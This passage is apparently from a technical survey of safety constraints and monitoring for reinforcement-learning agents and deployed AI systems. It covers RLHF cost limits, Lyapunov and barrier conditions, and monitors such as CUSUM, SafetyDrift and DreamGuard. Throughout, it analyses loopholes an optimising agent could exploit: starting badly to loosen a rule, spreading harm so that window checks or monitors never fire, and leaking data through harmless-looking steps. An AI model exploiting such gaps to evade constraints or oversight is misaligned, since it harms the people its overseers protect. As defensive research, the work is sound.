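Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness of *Safe RLHF*: it doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest with a stricter limit. It then uses the prompts it set aside to calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean cost. If the bound is too high, the method returns no model.

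In 30 trials with 1,000 training prompts each, all the models passed the test, and none broke the limit on a large separate set of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues also trained another model once under each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while *Safe RLHF* missed the two strictest.

However, the test gives high confidence in a quantity that allows compensation. Suppose half of a model's answers have a cost of 5 and half have a cost of −10. The mean is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the upper bound is:

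−2.5 + 1.28 × 7.5/√4,000 ≈ −2.35

The model meets a limit of zero even though half its answers are harmful. Lowering the limit helps only gradually, since a limit of −4 would still allow 40% of answers to be harmful.

The meaning of the limit is also unclear here. *Safe RLHF* trains its cost model partly on labels that mark each answer as harmful or harmless, which ties a cost of zero to the boundary between them. Chittepu and colleagues leave out these labels and train only on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, so the comparisons cannot determine which costs count as safe. Their cost model classed at least 97% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe, but that figure depends on the same arbitrary zero.

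The statistical test causes neither problem. A developer could run it on the share of answers that people label harmful and require, say, an upper bound of 1%. Harmless answers would then count as zero and could not earn credit.

### When good behaviour should count

For some harms, cancellation gives the right answer. An electric van that uses 10 kWh to climb a hill and recovers 4 kWh on the way down has used 6 kWh. Counting only the positive part of each step would give 10. A tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on the climate wherever it enters the air, so permanently removing a tonne in one country can make up for emitting one in another. Soot can't be offset this way because it mostly harms the people who live nearby.

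Even with energy, the order can matter. If the van starts with 8 kWh, it can't finish the climb, and the energy it would have recovered afterwards is no help. A running total that cannot fall below zero deals with the opposite order:

new total = max(0, old total + cost)

Under this rule, good steps can offset earlier harm but not later harm. In the speeding example, the running total reaches 180 whether the slow steps come before or after the fast ones, so both orders exceed a limit of 100. Some monitoring methods, such as CUSUM (see the section on watching deployed systems), also prevent good steps from offsetting later harm.

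Preventing an injury to one person does not make up for injuring another, because the person who is harmed does not benefit from the safety of others, as in the earlier example of the patients. If an agent prevents one injury and causes another, the two cancel out in a single total, as if both involved the same person, who ended up no worse off.

One objection is that public policy often trades risks between people. Letting ambulances exceed the speed limit puts other road users in slightly more danger, and most people accept this. But anyone may need an ambulance, so nearly everyone who bears the risk also stands to gain. That justification doesn't extend to a delivery robot that hurries past a school and makes up for it by driving carefully elsewhere, because the children near the school bear the risk and other people get the benefit.

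## Limits on the direction of change

Trend-based constraints limit how a safety quantity changes, whereas the constraints so far all limit an amount of harm. "Trend-based" is a descriptive label that covers at least five methods.

| Method | What it compares | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pure difference rule | cost of one step and of the next | cₜ₊₁ ≤ cₜ |
| Window comparison | total cost W of the last w steps and of the w steps before them | Wₜ ≤ Wₜ₋w |
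| Lyapunov decrease | a function L of the state, before and after a step | L(sₜ₊₁) ≤ L(sₜ) − Δ |
| Discrete-time control barrier function | safety margin h, before and after a step | hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − η)hₜ |
| Update rule | expected cost J of the policy, before and after a training update | Jₖ₊₁ ≤ Jₖ − εₖ |

The margin h, such as a robot's distance from a wall, is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative in unsafe states. The number η lies between 0 and 1, and Δ is positive.

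### Rules without a fixed limit

The pure difference rule and the window comparison set no fixed limit and compare readings only with earlier readings, so constant harm always passes. An agent that causes harm at all 1,000 steps of an episode satisfies the pure difference rule because its cost never rises, but an agent whose only harmful step is step 500 breaks it. Of the four schedules, Early and Rare pass, while Spread and Late fail.

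The agent can also loosen the rule by starting badly. Applying the condition repeatedly gives:

cₜ ≤ cₜ₋₁ ≤ … ≤ c₀

The agent chooses its cost at the first step, and that cost becomes the maximum for every later step. Suppose each unit of cost earns 1 unit of reward. Over a 1,000-step episode, an agent that starts at a cost of 1 can earn at most 1,000, while one that starts at 10 can earn 10,000. Starting at 10 would be more rewarding even with a one-off loss of 5,000. The rule also discourages temporary improvement. If the second agent lowers its cost to 2 for a single step, it can never go above 2 again, and loses 8 units of reward at every later step.

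A designer can close this loophole by capping the first cost at ξ. But then every later cost is also at most ξ, so the rule becomes a pointwise limit with an added ban on increases.

Comparing windows smooths out single bad steps but adds another loophole. The difference between the two windows is:

Wₜ − Wₜ₋w = (cₜ − cₜ₋w) + (cₜ₋₁ − cₜ₋w₋₁) + … + (cₜ₋w₊₁ − cₜ₋₂w₊₁)

If the costs repeat every w steps, each bracket is zero, so the pattern passes however large the costs are. With w = 40, Spread passes, and so would a cost of 1,000 at every 40th step. Checking several window lengths rules out some of these patterns but not all. Spread fails a second check with w = 30, but a pattern that repeats every 10 steps passes both checks, and constant harm passes for every w.

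A strict window rule is also hard to use when harm is random. If each step has an independent 2.5% chance of harm, a window of 40 steps contains more harm than the previous one about 35% of the time, even though the risk has not changed. If the rule tolerates some increase to allow for this noise, the increases can compound. When each window may exceed the previous one by 5%, the 25th can contain 3.2 times as much harm as the first.

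Pure trend rules are still useful when nobody knows what level is acceptable, because a rise can be a warning. That makes them better suited to alarms (see the section on watching deployed systems) than to constraints that an agent optimises against.

### Lyapunov conditions

Kushwaha and Biron (2025) explain in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that control engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system settles down and barrier functions to prove that it stays within limits. A Lyapunov function often resembles energy. A ball rolling with friction keeps losing energy, so it must eventually stop, even if nobody can predict where.

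*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) restricts an agent to actions that either reach a target set of states or lower a Lyapunov function L by at least Δ. Since L is positive everywhere outside the target, it can't keep falling there, and an agent starting in state s₀ must reach the target within L(s₀)/Δ steps, rounded up. This guarantee holds even if the agent chooses among these actions at random, so it covers exploration during training.

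Requiring L to fall by at least Δ at each step rules out constant harm, but it only keeps the agent among states where L is at most L(s₀), so a worse start allows worse states along the way. Suppose Δ is 1 and states with L above 50 are harmful. An agent that starts at L = 100 can spend 50 steps in harmful states, while one that starts at 60 can spend only 10. Perkins and Barto also note that a guaranteed fall can be unrealistic when outcomes are random. If a fall is only sufficiently likely at each step, and L has an upper bound, the agent still reaches the target with probability one, but it isn't guaranteed to do so by any fixed deadline.

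Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cap the starting value and make the agent pay for cost with a fall in L. Their condition, with s′ as the next state and d as the cost limit, is:

c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) in every state, with L(s₀) ≤ d

The expected cost of each step is at most the expected fall in L. L is never negative and is zero at the end of the episode, so adding up the falls gives an expected total cost of at most L(s₀), which is at most d. The trend rule therefore keeps the expected total within the limit for every policy the agent uses in training, whereas a Lagrangian method reaches the limit only eventually.

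The condition also has the weaknesses of a constraint on an expected total. For example, Rare satisfies it if the coin flip comes first. L is 25 before the flip. After the flip, L is 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and 0 in the rest, so its expected value is still 25.

How much harm the agent can concentrate in a few steps depends on how the designer constructs L. Chow and colleagues start with a known safe policy and distribute the unused part of its limit over the states. If the limit is 25 and the safe policy has an expected cost of 5, dividing the remaining 20 evenly over 1,000 steps gives 0.02 per step. If an action adds 1 unit of expected cost compared with the safe policy, the agent can then take it with a probability of at most 0.02 at each step, which prevents it from doing all its harm early.

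By contrast, maximising the sum of the allowances over all states assigns the whole 20 to the state that the safe policy visits least. If that policy visits the state in one episode out of 40, the allowance there is 20 × 40 = 800.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function ties the permitted change to the remaining margin. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, applied the discrete-time form to a two-legged robot walking among moving obstacles. The condition is:

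hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − η)hₜ, with 0 < η ≤ 1

Each step can use up at most a share η of the margin. Applying the condition t times gives:

hₜ ≥ (1 − η)ᵗ h₀

If h₀ is zero or more, the right side never falls below zero, so the system never leaves the safe set. With η = 0.1, a robot 10 metres from a wall can move at most 1 metre closer in the next step, but at 1 metre it can move only 10 centimetres closer. The margin can still shrink to about a tenth of its starting value in 22 steps, since 0.9²² is about 0.098.

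The parameter η sets where the condition falls between a pure trend rule and a pointwise limit. At η = 0, which the definition above excludes, the margin could never shrink. At η = 1, the condition becomes the ordinary pointwise rule, hₜ₊₁ ≥ 0. Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* that smaller values of η keep the system further from the boundary.

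The loopholes of pure trend rules are much less harmful here. A larger starting margin allows larger changes later, but it also means starting further from danger, and the margin can never fall below zero. A repeating pattern also has to stay within the safe set. But a robot can stay just inside the boundary forever, so small harms that h does not measure can still add up, as they can under any pointwise limit.

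Random disturbances weaken the guarantee. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) studies disturbances of unlimited size under a condition on the expected next margin. This condition bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed period but does not guarantee staying inside. For example, suppose h is 1 and η is 0.1. An action that leads to a margin of 1.1 with probability 99% and −18 with probability 1% passes because its expected next margin is about 0.91.

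### When actions take several steps to affect the margin

The condition can also fail without randomness if actions affect h only after a delay. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Liu and Belta (2025) define the relative degree as the number of steps before an action changes h.

Consider the earlier car, which can slow down by at most 5 m/s², with its distance from an obstacle as h and steps of a tenth of a second. Its speed now determines its distance at the next step:

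hₜ₊₁ = hₜ − 0.1vₜ

Braking at step t changes the speed only at step t + 1 and the distance only at step t + 2, so the relative degree is 2. A filter that checks hₜ₊₁ computes the same value for full braking and full acceleration. At 20 m/s the car travels 2 metres per step, so with η = 0.1 every action passes until the obstacle is 20 metres away, and every action fails after that. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so even if it brakes fully from 20 metres away, it would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

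The higher-order fix treats the slack in the first condition as a second margin:

ψₜ = hₜ₊₁ − (1 − η₁)hₜ

ψₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − η₂)ψₜ

The second line includes hₜ₊₂, which the action at step t can change. If h and ψ both start at zero or more, and the agent satisfies the second line at every step, neither becomes negative. Each extra step of delay requires one more margin. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) develops the idea in continuous time and applies it to cruise control, where h is the gap to the car in front minus a minimum distance.

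For the car, ψₜ equals η₁hₜ − 0.1vₜ, so keeping it at zero or more sets a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. This works only if the brakes are strong enough to keep the car within the limit. With η₁ = 0.1, the car may travel at 20 m/s when it is 20 metres away, but staying within the limit from there would take braking of 20 m/s², four times its maximum. With η₁ = 0.025, it may travel at 20 m/s only when it is at least 80 metres away, and braking of 5 m/s² is enough. This keeps the car safe, but it has to start slowing down at twice its actual stopping distance.

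Liu and Belta point out that such conflicts between safety conditions and control limits often leave a filter with no permitted action. Their method adds adjustable multipliers to the conditions, which makes a permitted action easier to find.

### A filter that works on some robots

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) tests a barrier filter that uses a model of the robot learned from 10,000 recorded steps. The filter tightens the condition by a margin to account for the model's prediction error. If no action satisfies the condition, the filter allows a violation but penalizes it heavily. The table gives the percentage of steps outside the safe set, averaged over three seeds. Plain SAC has no constraint.

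| Task | SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | 23.0 | 20.4 | 0 |
| Cart and pole, tracking | 35.0 | 33.2 | 0 |
| Drone, tracking | 12.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Walker, speed limit | 77.8 | 3.3 | 37.0 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 97.9 | 97.7 | 82.8 |

The filter removed all violations in the cart tasks without lowering the reward. For the drone, the constraint was a minimum altitude, which thrust affects only after a delay. Kushwaha and Biron therefore defined h as a weighted sum of vertical speed and altitude above the minimum, which made the margin about 40 times as responsive to thrust. A simple penalty in the reward did nearly as well on this task; it violated the constraint in 0.7% of steps and earned a higher reward.

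For the two running robots, the learned model was poor because a foot hitting the ground changes the speed abruptly. Kushwaha and Biron also argue that any action satisfies the condition once h is negative enough, but that does not follow from their formula. They used η = 0.9, so at the Walker's lowest recorded margin of −7.8, the next margin would have to be at least −0.78, or about −0.08 with the allowance for prediction error. A more likely explanation is that no available action could make such a large correction in one step and the filter let the violation through, which fits the high rate of such exceptions they report.

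Making the condition stricter did not reliably help the Walker. Lowering η to 0.7 cut violations to 6.7% of steps, but the filter overrode the agent 85% of the time and the reward fell from 2,607 to about 26. At η = 0.5, the condition was usually impossible to meet, so violations rose to 84.5%. Each setting had only one training run.

### CBF-RL

An agent that trains with a filter may come to depend on it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine a filter with a change to the reward, so that the agent can work without the filter after training. At each training step:

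1. The agent proposes a velocity v.
2. The filter checks whether ∇h · v ≥ −αh. The left side is how fast v would change the margin, and α sets how fast the margin may shrink.
3. If v fails, the filter replaces it with the nearest velocity that passes.
4. The agent receives its usual reward, minus a penalty for failing the check and another for the distance between its proposal and the filtered velocity.

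The check in step 2 is the continuous-time version of the barrier condition. Its solution is a simple formula, so it is fast enough for thousands of parallel simulations. Yang and colleagues prove that with short time steps of length Δt, it gives nearly the same bound as the discrete condition with η = αΔt. The error shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter.

They trained agents to reach a goal among obstacles in a two-dimensional world and tested each in 1,000 random layouts.

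| Training | Success with filter in the test | Success without filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward change | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward change only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The agent that trained with only a filter did worse without it than an agent with no safety training. It had never experienced the consequences of its own unsafe proposals. In the tests without a filter, almost all of the improvement came from the reward change. Adding the filter in training raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. With random disturbances to the robot's motion, it raised success more, from 87.6% to 91.7%.

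Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. For stairs, h was the distance between the moving foot and the next riser. Without a filter, the real robot steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, on which a robot trained without the method stumbled. These demonstrations do not give a failure rate. Removing the filter removes the guarantee that the margin stays above zero, and the 7.3% of test runs that failed without the filter show that training does not fully replace it.

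### Training updates that must lower expected cost

A trend rule can also apply to training itself. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use one in *SB-TRPO* to work towards a cost of zero. They object to positive cost limits, such as the usual 25, for harms like collisions with people, because no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable. They also argue that a positive limit confuses the safety requirement with a setting engineers tune to make training work. They accept positive limits for wear or battery use.

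The objection is convincing for catastrophic harm. When costs cannot be negative, a limit of zero on the expected total rules out all four schedules, even with discounting. Ray and colleagues' argument that some harm is too small to matter applies better to wear than to collisions. Wagner and colleagues also ran existing methods with a limit of 15 instead of 0. In the easier tasks, the agents used the allowance and became much less safe but gained little reward. In the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

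A target of zero makes training difficult. Under a Lagrangian method, the multiplier can never fall, because the average cost is never below the limit. While the policy breaks the limit, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost as much as it can. If a room contains both a valuable goal and a hazard, the quickest way to reduce cost may be to stop entering the room, so the agent never learns to reach the goal while avoiding the hazard.

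SB-TRPO requires only part of the possible reduction. Let Jₖ be the expected cost of the current policy, and J*ₖ the lowest expected cost that one update can reach, given a limit on how much the policy may change. The method picks the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies:

Jₖ₊₁ ≤ Jₖ − β(Jₖ − J*ₖ)

If the current cost is 40, the lowest reachable cost is 20 and β is 0.75, the next policy's cost can be at most 25. The agent can improve its reward within that limit. Setting β to 1 gives CPO's behaviour.

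Wagner and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and actions and exact updates, the expected cost converges to the lowest achievable value for any β above 0. If β is also below 1, the reward converges to the highest value possible at that cost. The rule avoids the loophole of constant harm because it requires the expected cost to fall whenever a safer policy is within reach. A worse starting policy doesn't raise the final cost, although it can cause more harm during training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting.

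The practical algorithm has to estimate the effects of each update. It calculates one step that improves reward and another that reduces cost, then combines them, giving the second just enough weight to achieve the required cost reduction. This weakens the guarantee. A small enough step lowers the cost, but reward is certain to improve only if the cost-reducing step does not lower reward.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on Safety-Gymnasium, setting the other methods' cost limit to zero. They trained each agent for 20 million steps, with five seeds. The table shows the percentage of episodes without any cost, and the average reward, counting the reward as zero in episodes with any cost.

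| Task | SB-TRPO: clean episodes | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: clean episodes | CPO: reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: clean episodes | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 | 81% | 11 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 | 78% | −0.49 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.38 | 93% | −1.3 | 89% | −0.19 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 | 79% | 0.09 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 | 75% | 0.23 |
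| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 | 60% | 72 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 48 | 99% | −3.8 | 33% | 1.3 |

SB-TRPO was the only one of these three methods to earn a clearly positive reward in every task. In the Push and Goal tasks, however, its cost stayed far above the intended zero. About a third of its episodes in the two Goal tasks involved some harm. CPO was safer there, but its agents achieved nothing useful. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of this gap to sparse cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend additional safeguards in deployment.

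A falling expected cost also does not show how harm is distributed. In Point Goal, SB-TRPO's mean cost was 18, so the 32% of episodes with any harm must have had a mean cost of about 56. The update rule would allow harm to become even more concentrated. In the example above, it permits a change from 40 harmful steps spread evenly over each episode to the Rare schedule, because the expected cost falls from 40 to 25.

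Timing within an episode can get worse in the same way. Wagner and colleagues discount later costs when they calculate expected cost, so a switch from Early to Late counts as progress. This matters only while the cost is above zero, but in the harder tasks the cost never reached zero.

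## Watching deployed systems for single events, totals and drift

Training constraints can fail, so engineers also monitor agents after release. A monitor checks a record of what the system does and raises an alarm when the record looks bad. It does not change what the agent has learned, but it gives people a chance to stop or repair the agent.

Because readings vary by chance, a monitor can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or detect real harm too late or not at all. A lower threshold gives faster detection but more false alarms. Engineers measure both with the average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. This number should be high while the system behaves normally and low once it gets worse.

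### Control charts

Factories have monitored machines this way since the 1920s, using methods known as statistical process control. The oldest, the Shewhart chart, checks each reading separately and raises an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations from the usual mean. If readings are normally distributed, chance alone triggers an alarm about once in 370 readings.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up smaller excesses:

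Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is how far the reading lies above the normal mean, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance subtracted each time. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. In *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift the engineer wants to detect. A reading above that halfway point is more likely if the shift has happened than if it hasn't, so it should raise the sum. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5.

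A third option is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which moves a fraction of the way, such as a fifth, towards each new reading. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook on quality control, gives the following average run lengths.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (moves by a fifth) |
|---|---|---|---|
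| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The Shewhart chart takes about four times as long as the CUSUM to detect a shift of one standard deviation, even though it also raises more false alarms. It is faster only for large shifts, so engineers often run the two together. These charts raise an alarm for shifts in either direction, but a safety monitor usually needs only the harmful one. Monitoring only that direction roughly doubles the time between false alarms.

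In an example from the same chapter, the normal mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. After seven readings, the mean rises to about 56.5. None of the 15 readings exceeds the Shewhart limit of 65. The CUSUM climbs from 0.14 to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, and raises an alarm at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the change. The EWMA raises an alarm at the tenth.

Engineers can also add run rules, which flag patterns across several readings, to a Shewhart chart. A rule that flags seven readings in a row on the same side of the mean would raise an alarm at the thirteenth reading. But such a run appears by chance about once every 127 readings, so this rule alone would cause false alarms about three times as often as the Shewhart limits. A rule that flags six rising readings in a row would not detect the change, because the longest rise in the data is four readings.

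### Why the sum cannot fall below zero

The maximum with zero in the CUSUM formula stops past good behaviour from offsetting later bad behaviour, like the running total in the section on offsetting. Suppose the readings stay one standard deviation below the normal mean for 100 steps, then rise to one above it. Without the maximum, the sum would fall by 1.5 per step to −150, then rise by 0.5 per step, taking 310 steps to reach 5. With the maximum, the sum is still zero when the readings rise, so it reaches 5 in ten steps.

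Suppose the reading is the raw cost of each step in the four schedules, with k = 0.05 and h = 5. Each harmful step then adds 0.95 to the sum, and each clean step subtracts 0.05 until the sum is zero. Early and Late both cause an alarm at their sixth harmful step, so delaying the harm does not allow more of it before the alarm. Rare causes an alarm at the sixth step of its bad episode, and the clean episodes before it do not postpone the alarm.

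Spread never triggers an alarm. Each harmful step raises the sum to 0.95, and the 39 clean steps that follow bring it back to zero. Over a million steps, Spread would cause 25,000 units of harm without the sum passing 1. Its average harm of 0.025 per step is below k, so the chart allows it, much as a pointwise limit allows small harms that add up.

When readings vary randomly, a shift smaller than k can still trigger an alarm, because chance sometimes pushes the sum over the threshold. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation triggers an alarm after about 139 readings on average, compared with 465 when nothing has changed. A smaller k would detect such shifts sooner, but Bourazas notes that it slows the chart's response to large ones.

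Engineers can also start the sum above zero, closer to an alarm, which is useful after a repair that may not have worked. Starting at h/2 cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

### A good record that hides a decline

Some monitors of machine learning models track the mean since deployment instead, which gives permanent credit for a good past. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define the running risk as the average expected loss over all predictions so far, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Their monitor works as follows:

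1. Before deployment, calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's normal risk.
2. After each new prediction whose correct answer becomes known, calculate a lower confidence bound on the running risk.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

The monitor ignores changes in the data that don't make the model much worse. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most δ, however long it runs and however often someone checks it. A control chart offers a much weaker guarantee, since it will eventually raise a false alarm. Newer work such as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) still uses the running mean.

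The definition of running risk has a cost, however. Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of its first n predictions, then in 20% of the next m, and the alarm threshold is 10%. The running risk passes the threshold when:

(0.05n + 0.20m)/(n + m) > 0.10, which gives m > n/2

After 1,000 good predictions, the decline stays hidden for another 500. After 100,000, it stays hidden for another 50,000, during which the model makes about 10,000 errors. Better estimates would not shorten the delay, because the calculation already assumes an exact running risk. A CUSUM of the errors with k = 0.1 and h = 5 would rise by 0.1 per prediction after the change and raise an alarm after roughly 50 predictions, however many good ones came before.

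Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to turn their test into a change detector by starting a new test at every prediction and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. Good results from before the change don't delay a test that starts when the change happens. However, the designer can no longer limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, only how often false alarms come on average. For a detector of this general kind, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows, so the most harmful changes are the quickest to detect.

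Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the risk at each moment instead of its average since deployment. Their monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the loss will exceed a limit ε:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε))

M is the money, z is the observed loss between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the risk never exceeds ε, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.1, the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 10 units.

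Timans and colleagues note that this test, too, takes longer to detect later shifts, because the earlier evidence of safety has to be overcome first. One reason is that their formula for λ sets the bet to zero as long as the average loss so far is below ε, so a long good record can keep the monitor from betting at all.

Their remedy is a sliding window that uses only recent readings, but it raises more false alarms. They tested a window of 365 readings on satellite images of land whose use changed over the years. The betting test had the shortest delays of the methods with a guarantee against false alarms. Comparing the running mean directly with the limit raised alarms too early because it left no margin for chance. The experiment therefore supports the guarantee but does not measure how long a good record can hide a decline.

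Monitoring can also miss a gradual decline when the baseline moves. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lists relying only on fixed thresholds as a common mistake, because gradual drift may never cross one. It recommends comparing an agent with its own recent behaviour and updating this baseline weekly or monthly, so that legitimate changes don't set off constant alarms. But small declines can then add up without an alarm, as they can when a rule compares each window only with the previous one. Keeping the original baseline for comparison would reveal them.

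### Harmless steps that together leak data

All these methods need a measure of harm at each step, or at least a correct answer that arrives later. We may have neither for a language-model agent that carries out tasks with tools such as files, code and email. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each step can look harmless, but together they leak data.

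The SafetyDrift monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. The first two values never go down, so an agent that has read a password counts as having read it for the rest of the task. Twelve rules convert the three values into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

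Dhodapkar and Pishori then estimated how often agents move from one level to another, using 285 recorded runs. From the mild level, an agent has a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of moving straight to violated. From elevated, the chance of a violation is 7% per step. The probability of a violation within two steps of the mild level is therefore:

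0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 24%

The probability within five steps is 46%. SafetyDrift calculates such probabilities separately for four types of task and intervenes when the probability passes a threshold. Checking a step takes less than a microsecond.

They tested it on 72 further runs, 38 with a violation and 34 without. They compared it with a filter that looks for risky tools and with a language model, Claude Haiku, that judged each step.

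| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for risky tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift raised its alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Showing the language model the last three actions made it more likely to flag any run, including the safe ones.

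However, the type of task may explain most of SafetyDrift's advantage. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 research and communication tasks and in 80 of 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of 157 technical tasks. A monitor that flagged every research, communication and data-handling task, without looking at any steps, would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and raise false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). These figures are almost the same as SafetyDrift's, so the test does not show that tracking the agent's steps improves detection.

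The labels are another weakness. SafetyDrift uses the same rules to define its risk levels and to label runs as containing a violation. The rules detect that an agent sent an email after seeing sensitive data, but not whether it removed the data first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some of the violations may therefore have been harmless.

They also report that every agent would eventually commit a violation if it ran forever without supervision. This follows from their model, in which every level has some probability of leading to a violation, and it has little bearing on short tasks. In technical tasks, the estimated chance of a violation within five steps was below 5% from every level.

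### Single actions and accumulated risk in one monitor

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that carries a summary of an agent's run from step to step. Before the agent takes a proposed action, the network produces one score for whether the action itself would cause harm and another for whether the run is heading towards harm. DreamGuard smooths the second score with both an exponentially weighted average and an average over recent steps.

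It then combines the three numbers so that any strong signal raises the total. Without its weights, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.61. It also blocks any single action with a high enough hazard score, regardless of the total.

To set a threshold, Lin and colleagues record the highest total in each safe run and choose a value that only a small share of these maximums exceed. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the 95th-lowest maximum. Using each run's maximum accounts for the many chances a monitor has to raise a false alarm during a long run.

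DreamGuard detected 96.3% of the unsafe runs from SafetyDrift and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones, probably one run out of 27. Lin and colleagues relabelled the data and did not test the original SafetyDrift monitor, so these results are not directly comparable with SafetyDrift's own.

Lin and colleagues then applied the same thresholds to other benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, DreamGuard detected 76.9% of unsafe runs, but its false alarm rate rose to 29.4%. A threshold set on safe runs limits false alarms only if later safe runs resemble them. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the monitor for each new setting.

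They also removed parts of the system in tests on ASSE-Security, a benchmark that covers data leaks and unauthorised access. Removing the score for single actions cut detection from 77.2% to 37.5%. Removing the score for accumulated risk raised detection to 83.4%, but also raised false alarms from 9.8% to 24.9%. Detection on this benchmark therefore depended mostly on the single-action score, while the accumulated-risk score mainly reduced false alarms. Most hazards in the benchmark are immediate, so the relative importance of the two scores could differ for slow leaks.

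### Interrupting neither too early nor too late

An alarm can also come at the wrong moment in a dangerous run. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 1,139 simulated agent runs, each with two turns marked. The earliest-signal turn is when a sign of the risk first becomes visible. The trigger turn is when continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one run, the first sign is a label marking some files as critical, and the trigger is the agent's command to delete them without confirmation.

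A monitor receives the run one turn at a time and decides whether to interrupt. It succeeds if it names the right type of risk and interrupts before the trigger, but not before the earliest signal. Sun and colleagues tested 16 language models in this role. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Right time and right risk | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.7% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
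| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.4% | 31.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 29.7% | 25.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 | 28.2% | 46.6% | 0.4% |

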